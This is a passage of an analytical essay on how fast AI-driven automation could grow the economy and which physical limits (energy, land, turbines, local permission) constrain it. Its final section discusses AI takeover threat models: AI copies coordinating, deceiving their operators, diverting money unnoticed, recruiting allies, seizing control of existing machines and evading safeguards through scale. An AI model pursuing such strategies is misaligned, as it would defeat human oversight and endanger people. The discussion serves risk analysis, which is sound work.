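The chatbot's ratings affect the simulations as well. Jones and Tonetti use a number, Φ, to measure how strongly extra output feeds back into more output through research, automation and investment. If Φ is below 1 and machines gradually approach doing every task, growth eventually settles at:

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

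In the slow case, Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, so economic growth very slowly approaches 19 percent a year. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, halving the automation rate would lower Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3 percent. The ratings are far too rough to distinguish between these outcomes.

The best argument for the slow case is historical. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites Jones's observation that average US income has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet apparently didn't change that rate. But this record is weak evidence about a technology that could take over most of the remaining tasks, since none of those earlier ones could.

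### Replies to the simulations

Coey replied to the January draft in March 2026. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea improves machines at every task, so nobody can aim research at the bottleneck. Coey expects companies to aim their research there, as in Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change. He also points out that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself.

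Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose number grows with investment in AI. This would relieve a shortage of programmers or accountants, but digital workers without bodies can't rewire a building. He points out that the model assigns each task either to people or to machines, not to both together. If better tools also made people faster at the remaining tasks, those tasks would hold back growth less. Coey admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them, and he gives no growth forecast of his own.

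Bayesian Investor, a blogger who replied in July 2026, expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, a doubling time of about 2.6 years. He cites a σ of 0.2, so Jones and Tonetti seem to have lowered their value again since March. But he argues that σ between tasks stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labor. In his view, the disagreement is almost entirely about when robots will match a typical person at general physical work. He expects this around 2030, whereas he reads the slow simulation as implying the 2040s or later.

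His evidence is that the length of tasks AI can complete has been rising rapidly, according to the evaluation group METR, and he believes the pattern will extend to physical work. That is a big extrapolation, because a robot practicing on real wiring is slow and breaks things, unlike a program practicing on coding problems. Still, he is right to ask whether robots can do the manual work. If they can, the growth rate depends on how quickly machines can multiply. Otherwise, it depends on people.

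### If computers can do every job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all work, given enough computing power. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while writing literature may be supplementary.

Suppose AI did half of the bottleneck work and people did the other half. As computing power grew, AI's half would expand while the human half stayed the same size, so using some of the extra computing power in the human half would become worthwhile. Restrepo shows that AI therefore ends up doing every type of bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. From then on, output grows at the same rate as computing power, without any other technical progress.

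Restrepo doesn't forecast that rate, but he cites figures showing that the world's computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, doubling every 2.7 years. If it kept that pace, output would double every 2.7 years too. But the model includes physical work by assuming that computers can control whatever machines the work requires, and by treating computing power, where necessary, as a bundle that also includes energy. A bundle that had to include power plants and excavators would probably grow more slowly than computing power did in those years, when each generation of chips was much better than the last.

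*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) drops this assumption. Moravec's paradox is the observation that work people find easy, such as picking things up, tends to be hard for machines, and vice versa. If some essential physical task cannot be automated, people keep doing it and earning a share of income, however much computing power there is.

In Bara's numerical example, computers need ten million times as much computing power for an hour of physical work as for an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows by 22 percent a year, there is enough for all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and for the physical work after 92. Both the growth rate and the computing power needed for physical work are rough estimates. If computing power doubled every year, the wait for physical work would be 27 years instead of 92. Bara cites a range of 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second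 for controlling a robot, and the example uses a value near the top. With the lowest value and the original growth rate, the wait would be 64 years.

While people still do the physical work, growth in the example would be 10 percent a year, half the growth rate of computing power. This assumes that σ between cognitive and physical work is 1. If σ were below 1, a fixed number of workers would eventually stop growth. The example also leaves out the robots, which factories have to build however much computing power there is.

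### Factories that build factories

The most direct way to estimate how fast machines could multiply is from how long they take to build. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from the build time for new power plants and high-tech factories, which is about one to three years. Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in ten months. If automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three quarters of the existing factories are doing so at any time, the total grows by 75 percent every two years and doubles every 2.5 years.

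MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. Their $100,000 robot replaces workers paid $50,000 a year and works five times their hours, so it does $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 for electricity, maintenance and other costs, it earns back its price in under six months. Binder's cheaper robot would do so in six weeks.

These payback times are a poor guide to how fast robots could multiply. They are based on today's wages, but once robots are common enough to compete with one another, their earnings will drop toward the cost of making and running them. And a robot maker that doubles its money in six months still has to wait for its next factory to be built. But a short payback time means that investors will build robots as fast as they can.

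Binder uses a more detailed method based on input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other and so show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more of them. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which sets out the underlying analysis, combines these tables with data on how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything.

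With US production methods from 2017, a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If it reinvested only half its output, output would double every 20 months. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, says output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

This is much faster than the reinvestment formula suggests. An economy that reinvested everything and got 0.4 units of output a year from each unit of capital would take 2.3 years to double. For an economy to double in one year, each dollar of capital has to produce up to a dollar's worth of new capital. Binder's economy can do this because it makes mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories, and few consumer goods and services.

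Binder also assumes 2017 production methods, so an industry can't make up for missing steel with more electricity or more thought. Physical output in the calculation still doubles every year. Once an economy can reproduce every input, a low σ no longer prevents rapid growth, because no input has to replace another.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | 28 years, at the growth rate of 2075 | Machines improve as in US private business |
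| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | 8 years, at the growth rate of 2040 | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
| Restrepo | 2.7 years | Computing power grows as in 1980–2007 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factories | 2.5 years | Two years to copy a factory, three quarters reinvested |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, robots | Under 6 months | Time for a robot to earn back its price |
| Binder, half reinvested | 20 months | US input–output tables |
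| Binder, all reinvested | About 1 year | US input–output tables |

The short doubling times describe an economy that is already automated. Ours has very few autonomous robots, and the machine tools for building more are scarce. In Binder's own simulation of the build-out, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. The economy's overall production would take several years to double. *GATE* similarly includes adjustment costs that slow the build-up of both computing hardware and other capital.

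### Kindergartens and machine tools

Part of the gap between 2.5 percent growth and yearly doubling arises because Jones and Tonetti measure income, which covers everything people buy, while Binder measures physical output. Cost disease therefore slows growth in Jones and Tonetti's measure but not in Binder's. If goods start as a tenth of spending, the output of services stays the same and σ between goods and services is 0.5, doubling the output of goods every year for ten years raises real income by only 11 percent in total.

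The models also differ in what it takes to build a machine. Jones and Tonetti's economy uses every task to produce a single good, which people consume, invest or spend on research. If nobody can automate kindergarten teaching, robot production slows. In Binder's automated economy, a robot factory needs steel, electricity and machine tools, and it makes no difference whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. Binder's assumption seems more realistic for this question, because today's factories depend on schools and hospitals mainly through their workers, and an automated factory has none.

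So the weak links that matter for physical growth are in industry itself, in mining, construction, chipmaking and repair. Even there, production could grow a lot if only a few tasks still needed people. If people still had to do one task in twenty, Binder argues, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. That is true even if tasks combine in fixed proportions. But it assumes that everyone can learn the remaining task. If the task is maintaining chipmaking equipment, production will run short of qualified people much sooner.

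### What robots can do now

All the fast estimates depend on capable robots. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They found such growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labor, but ruled out high confidence, partly because of open questions about physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation.

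Prices have become less of an obstacle. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000 when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025. In August 2026, according to Binder, the Chinese company Unitree was selling its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. The low price of a small robot doesn't show that one able to do a worker's job would be as cheap, but these prices suggest that Binder's figure of $30,000 is reasonable for the hardware. Binder argues that a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car.

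MacAskill and Moorhouse put current production at perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Reaching a billion a year would take about 17 doublings, which is 8 years if each takes six months, 17 years if each takes a year, and 41 years if each takes 2.5 years. Carmakers could shorten this by converting their plants. A billion humanoids would weigh roughly as much as all the cars the world makes in a year. An automated industry would also use many robotic arms, cranes and excavators.

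Skill is the weakest point. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. Binder reports that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Robots long failed at both tasks because cloth and cardboard bend unpredictably. But the tasks are light, repetitive and forgiving of mistakes, unlike most work on a building site.

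There is good evidence that control is the main thing robots lack. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. If a machine can do skilled work when a person steers it, better software could in principle steer it instead. However, these machines were worth using mostly where people couldn't go or needed unusual precision. They don't show that a cheap robot could lay bricks all day for years without breaking down.

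How well a robot works affects its economics at least as much as its price does. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, a robot that works at a person's pace pays for itself in under six months. At half that pace it takes a year, at a fifth it takes four years, and at a tenth it never pays for itself. A $20,000 robot with proportionally lower running costs would pay for itself in a year even at a tenth of a person's pace. But it saves no labor if somebody has to stand next to it and correct its mistakes.

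Until robots are reliable enough to work unsupervised, a boom in building them would increase the demand for manual workers. Binder expects that investors would at first compete for machinery and construction workers, and that more people might work in factories while the boom lasted.

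## Do land, energy and materials set a final limit?

An economy of factories that build factories can double every year or two only while everything it needs also doubles. It can make more robots, furnaces and power lines, but it can't make more land, sunlight or uranium ore. How soon a shortage of these inputs stops growth depends on how much of them is still unused and how well other inputs can replace them.

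### One input that never grows

Suppose land earns 5 percent of income and combines with all other inputs, including machines and thinking, by the CES formula. Land stays fixed while the other inputs multiply.

| σ | Output, ten times everything else | Output, 1,000 times everything else | Ceiling | Land's share of income at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | nearly 100% |
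| 0.5 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 | 98% |
| 1 | 8.9 | 708 | none | 5% |
| 2 | 9.3 | 906 | none | 0.2% |

If σ is below 1, landowners end up with almost all the income, and nobody has a reason to build another robot. If it is above 1, land gradually stops mattering.

The σ = 1 case is less simple than the table suggests, because machines wear out. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a set of growth models in which machines take over more and more tasks, includes one with a fixed input, M (minerals or matter). M has a σ of 1 with everything else and accounts for 10 percent of income. Doubling all the machines then raises output by only 87 percent, so replacing worn-out machines eventually takes up all investment, as it did when manual labor was fixed. After that, only better technology can raise output.

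That point can be very far away. In the reinvestment example, where free cognitive labor raised growth to 7 percent a year, output would level off at about 2,600 times its starting level if machines did all the work and land earned 10 percent of income.

The fixed input matters much sooner for wages. In the model, wages can rise forever without a fixed input, as long as machines take over tasks slowly enough. Adding one makes investment eventually fall behind automation, even if some tasks always remain for people. In a simulation with steady automation, wages peak after about 10 years. After 25 years, people are no longer scarce and earn no more than the machines that could replace them.

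### Why a small cost share is little comfort

Americans spent 6.7 percent of GDP on energy in 2022, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The share was 4.8 percent in 2020 and 5.6 percent in 2021, which was among the lowest since 1970. Land's share is harder to measure because rents and profits usually pay for land and buildings together, but US estimates tend to be around 5 percent. *Measuring Factor Income Shares at the Sector Level* (Valentinyi and Herrendorf, 2008) found that land's share is by far the largest in agriculture.

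These shares are small because supply has kept up with demand, or because people found things to produce that need little land. They would rise if supply stopped growing and σ were low. If energy's share were 6 percent, its supply were fixed and everything else were unlimited, the ceiling formula implies that output could rise about 17-fold at σ = 0.5 and 3.3-fold at σ = 0.3. At 0.14, the rough value for German gas in 2022, output could rise by only 58 percent. That last figure applies only to a sudden shortage, but it shows that an input with a small share can still tightly limit output.

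The same problem affects a more optimistic calculation. *Explosive growth from AI automation* estimates that growth of 30 percent a year or more is possible, even as research keeps getting harder, if the inputs that an economy can multiply account for at least 68 percent of production. Land and energy together account for far less than the remaining 32 percent today. But if σ is 0.5 and land's share starts at 5 percent, it passes 32 percent once everything else has grown about ninefold. The calculation is therefore much stronger evidence that a boom could start than that it could last.

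### How much energy and land is left

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's energy use at about 633 exajoules a year, which equals a constant supply of 20 terawatts. *A fundamental look at supply side energy reserves for the planet* (Perez and Perez, 2022) puts the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface at 79,000 terawatts, or about 3,900 times current energy use.

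Much of the sunlight that reaches Earth falls on oceans, and people want some of the land for farms and forests. Penn State's course page *Solar Energy Potential and Utilization* gives a figure for harvestable sunlight on land that is about 1,100 times world energy use in 2018. Perez and Perez find that solar power could meet the world's energy demand 12 times over, after subtracting land that other uses rule out and allowing for the efficiency of panels. If everything ran on electricity, which wastes less energy than burning fuel, solar power could meet demand 27 times over.

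| Limit | Multiple of energy demand | Time to reach it at 3% growth | Time if demand doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, within land and efficiency limits | 12 | 84 years | 7 years |
| The same, with everything electrified | 27 | 111 years | 10 years |
| All harvestable sunlight on land | 1,100 | 237 years | 20 years |
| All sunlight at the surface | 3,900 | 280 years | 24 years |

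The largest limit in the table is over 300 times the smallest, but growth with a two-year doubling time would reach the largest only 17 years after the smallest. The exact limit therefore matters less than the growth rate. If energy use grows as fast as output, an economy on Earth that doubles every two years will have to slow down in less than three decades, though it can become many times larger than today's before then.

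Powering today's world with solar panels would take little land. If panels turn a fifth of the light into electricity, Penn State's figures imply that they would have to cover about half a percent of the world's land, or roughly the area of Texas. Gaps between the rows would double or triple that area. But if energy use doubled five times, the panels alone would cover about 15 percent of all land, and the gaps could bring the total close to half.

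*Explosive growth from AI automation* makes a similar argument about land for buildings. Built-up areas occupy about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, which leaves room for somewhat less than a hundredfold expansion. Even if output could only grow a hundredfold, it could grow 30 percent a year for almost 18 years. Based on the history of growth alone, the paper puts the chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold at 40 percent. After examining the actual quantities of land and energy, it considers them unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

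Both comparisons assume that each unit of output needs as much energy and land as it does now. Better engineering and taller buildings would reduce those needs. If an economy halved the energy it needs per unit of output, its output could double once more before reaching the energy limit. That doubling would take 23 years at 3 percent growth but only two years in a boom.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Averaged over the Earth's surface, this comes to about 0.04 watts per square meter, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much the planet would warm if energy use kept growing:

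ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q / ((1−A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

ΔT is the warming and T is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin. Q is the waste heat per square meter, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square meter), and A is the fraction of sunlight the Earth reflects, about 0.3.

With 100 times today's energy use, Q is 4 watts and the planet warms by about 1.2°C. With 500 times, it warms by about 6°C. Balbi and Lingam note that this could be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. They think their formula gives too low a figure, because it leaves out feedbacks by which warming causes more warming.

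A limit on waste heat restricts nuclear energy more than solar energy, because a reactor releases heat that would otherwise have stayed in its fuel, while most of the sunlight a panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway. For the same amount of energy, an ideal panel adds at most 30 percent as much heat as a reactor, though real panels have a smaller advantage.

Fusion would therefore not remove the limit that heat sets on energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, to supply more than twenty million times the energy in all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. But if people used it on Earth, heat would stop energy use from growing beyond a few hundred times today's level, with almost all the deuterium still in the sea.

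They conclude that continued growth would have to move into space. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts, and SpaceX has already applied for permission to launch data centers into orbit. One of the two works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic is sound. However, their model assumes, rather than estimates, that someone can build and launch solar collectors fast enough to keep an economy doubling.

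### Stocks and flows

Sunlight limits how much energy people can use each year, while a uranium deposit limits how much they can use in total. IEA SHC's *A Fundamental Look at Supply Side Energy Reserves for the Planet* (2015) makes this distinction by counting all the recoverable fuel in the ground but only one year's worth of sun and wind.

Dividing a stock by current use overstates how long it will last if use grows. Nachtrieb and Smith list 10.7 million tons of uranium resources, and reactors use about 59,000 tons a year, so the supply would last about 180 years at today's rate. It would last about 60 years if use grew by 3 percent a year, and 12 years if use doubled every two years. These figures leave out deposits that nobody has looked for yet and reactors that need less fuel, but with use doubling that fast, a stock ten times larger would last less than seven years longer.

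Machines don't use up metals such as copper and rare earths the way they use up energy. When a motor wears out, a recycler can recover most of its copper. The amount in the ground therefore limits how many motors can exist at once rather than how long people can go on using them. Thinking can also help more with metals than with energy, because designers can often replace one metal with another. For example, aluminum can replace copper in a cable if the cable is made thicker.

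### What holds up data centers now

None of these physical limits explains why construction takes so long today. AI data centers are a good test case because the companies that want them have plenty of money, engineers and access to AI. OpenAI and SoftBank's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak, as much as 313,000 typical American homes, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026).

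Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble delivering it to them. Osmonbekov reported in September 2026 that power lines and grid connections can take years (*AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). According to Mercer's *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (2026), a data center takes one to three years to build, and the grid infrastructure for it takes five to 15.

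More cognitive labor could ease part of this shortage. Suppose a regional grid can deliver 100 gigawatts, and demand averages 60 but reaches 95 on the hottest afternoons. New data centers that need 15 gigawatts would overload it at those peaks. If they cut their use to 5 gigawatts for a few hours, they can connect without any new power lines. Forecasting the peaks, moving the computing to other times or places, and checking that the grid stays stable are all cognitive labor. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that developers are becoming more flexible and turning to technologies they once considered too unwieldy. But as with the stamping presses, the gains are limited by the idle hours available. Once data centers have used those hours, the region needs more lines and power plants.

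Many developers want gas turbines for their own power plants, but turbines take time and investment to build. The manufacturer GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts of them in the second quarter of 2026 and signed orders and reservations for 20, according to its *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026). Its total under contract rose from 100 to 116 gigawatts, almost ten years of deliveries at that quarter's pace. Jaffe (2026) reported in August that the company had scheduled deliveries as late as 2031, and that its competitors Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi had backlogs of 69 and 35 gigawatts.

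GE Vernova could have expanded sooner. In October 2025 its chief executive saw no justification for going beyond 20 gigawatts a year, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. By July 2026 the company planned to make 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030, according to Arkolith's *GE Vernova's 116 GW Backlog Tests AI Power Demand*. At that pace its output would double in about seven years, much more slowly than the robot factories in the fast growth estimates. The seven years is not a physical limit. The slower pace comes partly from caution, since a company that builds a factory for a boom still has to pay for it if the boom ends.

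Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are also scarce. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in which large transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive after being ordered, and the largest took 144. Buyers have responded by ordering equipment early. Chevron, for example, ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. Ordering early shortens one buyer's wait, but the factory makes no more turbines than before, so another buyer waits longer.

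Martucci also reports a shortage of skilled labor. Training an electrician in the United States usually takes four or five years, much of it on building sites. AI could teach the theory and guide a less experienced worker through a job, but somebody still has to pull the cable. Chips and memory need new factories too. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* expects chips and the equipment that makes them to be a short-term bottleneck that investment can remove. Mercer says electricity is already the tighter constraint for some projects.

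### Permission to build

Investment can't remove every obstacle, because people can refuse to have a data center nearby. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that on November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data center construction. Only one town voted against restrictions.

Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, about a fiftieth of what the Stargate campus needs, and others banned all data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Voters worried about water, electricity, noise and how much land data centers take up.

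Better engineering could meet some of these objections, for example with quieter cooling that uses less water, and companies could offer to lower residents' electricity bills. But a town may still say no, and no amount of planning gives a developer the right to build there.

So far, the votes probably affect where companies build more than how much they build. The Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*, an opinion piece, cites an estimate that more than 1,500 data centers are in development, so 41 local votes leave most of them unaffected. Companies can usually replace one site with another, but that becomes harder if most places object, and the same piece cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of people opposed AI data centers in their area. An automated economy that doubled every two years would also need land for mines, factories and solar farms. Companies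 would have to ask for that land again and again, each time from people who already had more of these sites nearby.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* argues that governments are unlikely to be able to hold back such a valuable technology for long. Britain once banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints until Britain gave up in the 1840s. A ban on a building is much easier to enforce, since nobody can hide a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts. But a town's ban applies only within its borders, so the developer can still try the next county or another country.

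## Would physical bottlenecks stop many AI systems from gaining power over people?

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI systems could overpower humanity even if they were no smarter than people. In his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he leaves aside whether they would try and considers only whether they could succeed if they all worked together against people. Physical limits might seem to prevent this, since even a million AI planners couldn't get tanks if they couldn't get industrial presses. Such limits already affect data centers, which towns can refuse and a shortage of transformers can delay for years.

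Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so the computers used for training could run many copies. Karnofsky supposes that the first system able to do any remote worker's job takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing used to train it could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. If running a copy took ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing, so he thinks their number could soon reach billions.

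Even 300 million copies would need about 32 million Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that does about 10^15 operations a second, running at full capacity. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw around 45 gigawatts, as much as 37 data centers the size of the Stargate campus in Texas. Newer chips use less power for the same work, but this many copies would still run in data centers that people own, supply with electricity and can switch off.

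Karnofsky accepts that physical bottlenecks would make it harder for AI systems to gain power. But he expects people to build the hardware because using AI is profitable. He also thinks the systems could find somewhere safe from shutdown. Human allies might own servers on their behalf, or the systems might deceive the company that runs them about what they are doing.

He has a similar answer to the objection that AI systems have no bodies. He says they could recruit people, operate equipment remotely, and make money from research or trading. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet, and thinks we should worry about them if they wanted to bring down our civilization.

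Bottlenecks do weaken the part of Karnofsky's argument about money. He imagines AI copies earning as much as well-paid scientists and traders, whose pay is high because their skills are scarce. In the equal-weights example with σ at 0.5, suppose AI systems double the supply of thinking. Human and AI thinkers together then earn a third of output, so the AI half earns a sixth. If the supply grows to ten times the original, the AI share drops to about 8 percent, and at a thousand times it drops to 0.1 percent. A vast population of AI systems that compete with one another would earn less in total than a smaller one.

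Still, a sixth of world output is more than six times what governments spend on their armed forces, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put at 2.5 percent of world GDP in 2024. If the AI systems coordinated, as Karnofsky assumes, they could also withhold some of their work to keep its price up. A bigger obstacle is that the money would normally go to the companies that run the systems, so the systems would have to divert some of it without anyone noticing.

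### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that capable AI would gain much power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they define power as the ability to modify one's environment and argue that power matters more than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. By the same reasoning, a brilliant AI system without tools has very little power.

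Some people expect AI to keep getting more capable, so they want to stop capable systems from acquiring power. Many people who worry about superintelligence think this is hopeless and focus on alignment, making sure AI systems don't want to act against human interests.

The barriers Narayanan and Kapoor describe are mostly rules about access rather than shortages of machines. Under the principle of "least privilege" from computer security, each system can access only what it needs for its task. A planner in the stamping factory, for example, could change the schedule but couldn't override a press's safety limits or pay a supplier. Other safeguards include audits, actions that people can reverse, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that companies will want these controls anyway, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes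 to make business sense.

In a September 2025 follow-up guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Kapoor similarly argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems can't wield real-world power without human and institutional choices.

This is a good reply to anyone who imagines an AI system escaping a sealed data center through intelligence alone, but a weaker one to Karnofsky. He thinks companies will let AI systems make high-level decisions and operate vehicles, robots and perhaps weapons, because doing so is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people will be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish, but they think the risk of losing control will deter them. They and Karnofsky mainly disagree about how carefully people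 will limit AI systems' access, which no estimate of σ can settle.

Many of the allies in Karnofsky's scenario could be people who are simply doing business. A landlord who rents out a warehouse at a generous price is acting in his own interest, and he may not know or care who the customer is. AI systems could gain allies like him even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

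A largely sympathetic commentary published by O'Reilly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor only touch on the risks of scale, meaning AI's ability to act at greater volume and speed than ever before. If a safeguard stops 99.9 percent of attempts to get around it, a single attempt by a dishonest employee will probably fail, but a million independent attempts would succeed about a thousand times. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, because copies of one system may all fail for the same reason and the first few failures should put people on guard.

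Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their conclusions. They exclude military AI, where access to machines matters most, because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. In the guide, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, with AI systems repeatedly building better ones. They thought the field was nowhere close to this. According to an interview with the economist Charles Jones presented by McDowell (2026), by June 2026 AI could already do everything the best software engineer does on a computer, or would easily get there within five years. Software engineering is an important part of AI research, though not all of it.

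### How many machines would it take?

The ceiling on what free thinking can produce also applies to a side in a conflict. Suppose people and AI systems each control some of the world's machines, and each side's strength is simply what it can produce. People have the usual amount of thinking per machine, while the AI side has as much as it could ever use. With equal weights on thinking and physical inputs, the AI side needs the following share of the machines to match people:

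| σ | Output per machine with unlimited thinking | Share of machines the AI side needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 2.83 | 26% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 11% |

If people have plenty of loyal AI systems working for them, the AI systems opposing them need half the machines, whatever the value of σ. So a lot depends on Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems would coordinate with one another. He dismisses the idea that rival companies and governments would keep each other's AI in check, because he thinks this fails if the systems share goals that people don't. If only some AI systems turned against people, those systems would lose most of their advantage in thinking.

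A side that started with almost nothing would also need a long time to catch up. Suppose it begins with a thousandth of the world's machines and σ is 0.5. It would have to multiply them about 500-fold, which takes nine doublings. If automated industry doubles every one to two years, that would take nine to 18 years, even if people build nothing more in the meantime. The AI side would need mines, power plants and construction sites, which are hard to hide.

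But people face the same bottlenecks. If it takes years to build new factories, people can't quickly replace what they lose or build new defenses either. A low limit on total output doesn't protect them by itself, because the outcome of a conflict depends on how that output is divided between people and AI systems.

### Other people's machines

Taking over a machine shifts the balance more than building one, because people lose what the AI side gains. Suppose the AI side has 20 machines, people have 80, and σ is 0.5. To draw level, the AI side would have to build 20 new machines or take over about 13 existing ones. If it found a way to control the existing machines, it could take over 13 in a month, whereas building 20 might take years.

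An AI system also doesn't need to own the machines it uses. Apple designs the iPhone and pays Foxconn to make it, so Apple's designers direct an enormous amount of machinery that belongs to another company. An AI system with money and a human representative could place orders with existing factories in the same way. Generals and presidents also have almost no physical strength of their own, and they command armies because other people follow their orders.

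Relying on others has its own risks. Jones recalls that Foxconn had trouble making the iPhone 15 to the required standard, which left Apple with fewer phones and considerably lower profits. An AI system that took control of a factory's computers would still need people to repair the presses, deliver the steel and keep the electricity on. It would face a greater risk than Apple did, because those people could stop helping once they realized what they were working for.

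As long as machines need manual workers, the physical bottleneck gives people some leverage, but they may find it hard to use. Each worker might be afraid or have a good salary to lose, and would have to trust millions of others to refuse to work as well. Many unpopular governments have stayed in power because their opponents couldn't organize. Workers also can't refuse unless they know what is happening, and many of the methods Karnofsky describes rely on looking like ordinary business.

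The leverage would also shrink as robots took over the manual work. People would probably build those robots themselves to get cheaper goods. Physical bottlenecks would affect how long this took, but an AI system willing to wait would not have to build anything secretly.

### Breaking one link

Jones, a leading advocate of the view that weak links will slow AI's economic benefits, adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may speed up its risks. In the interview presented by McDowell, he explained that someone can ruin a chain by breaking just one link, but has to improve every weak link to make it stronger.

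The CES formula shows how lopsided this can be. Suppose output depends on ten equally important tasks. The table compares what happens to output when one task increases tenfold and when it falls to a tenth.

| σ | Output when one task rises tenfold | Output when one task falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +5% | −74% |
| 0.5 | +10% | −47% |
| 1 | +26% | −21% |
| 2 | +48% | −13% |

A lower σ means that improving a single task helps less and that its failure does more damage. People who think σ is low therefore have good reason to doubt that AI could quickly produce an overwhelming arsenal, but they should also be more worried about sabotage.

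Jones was at first reassured when his simulations showed that the economic benefits of AI would take decades to arrive, because he assumed the dangers would take just as long. He then realized that an AI system that matched the best human hackers could do enormous harm by attacking the power grid or the financial system, even if most of the economy hadn't changed. He now says he is probably more worried than he was a year earlier.

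His examples are mostly about causing harm, which is easier than gaining power. The damage may also be temporary. German industry coped with the raids on its ball-bearing plants, and the Allies crippled its fuel supply only by bombing the same fuel plants repeatedly. AI systems would also need the things they damaged. Their chips need electricity, and Jones's slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* list ASML's chipmaking machines as another weak link. AI systems that brought down the grid would shut themselves down unless they had their own power supply, and they might cope less well than people without electricity.

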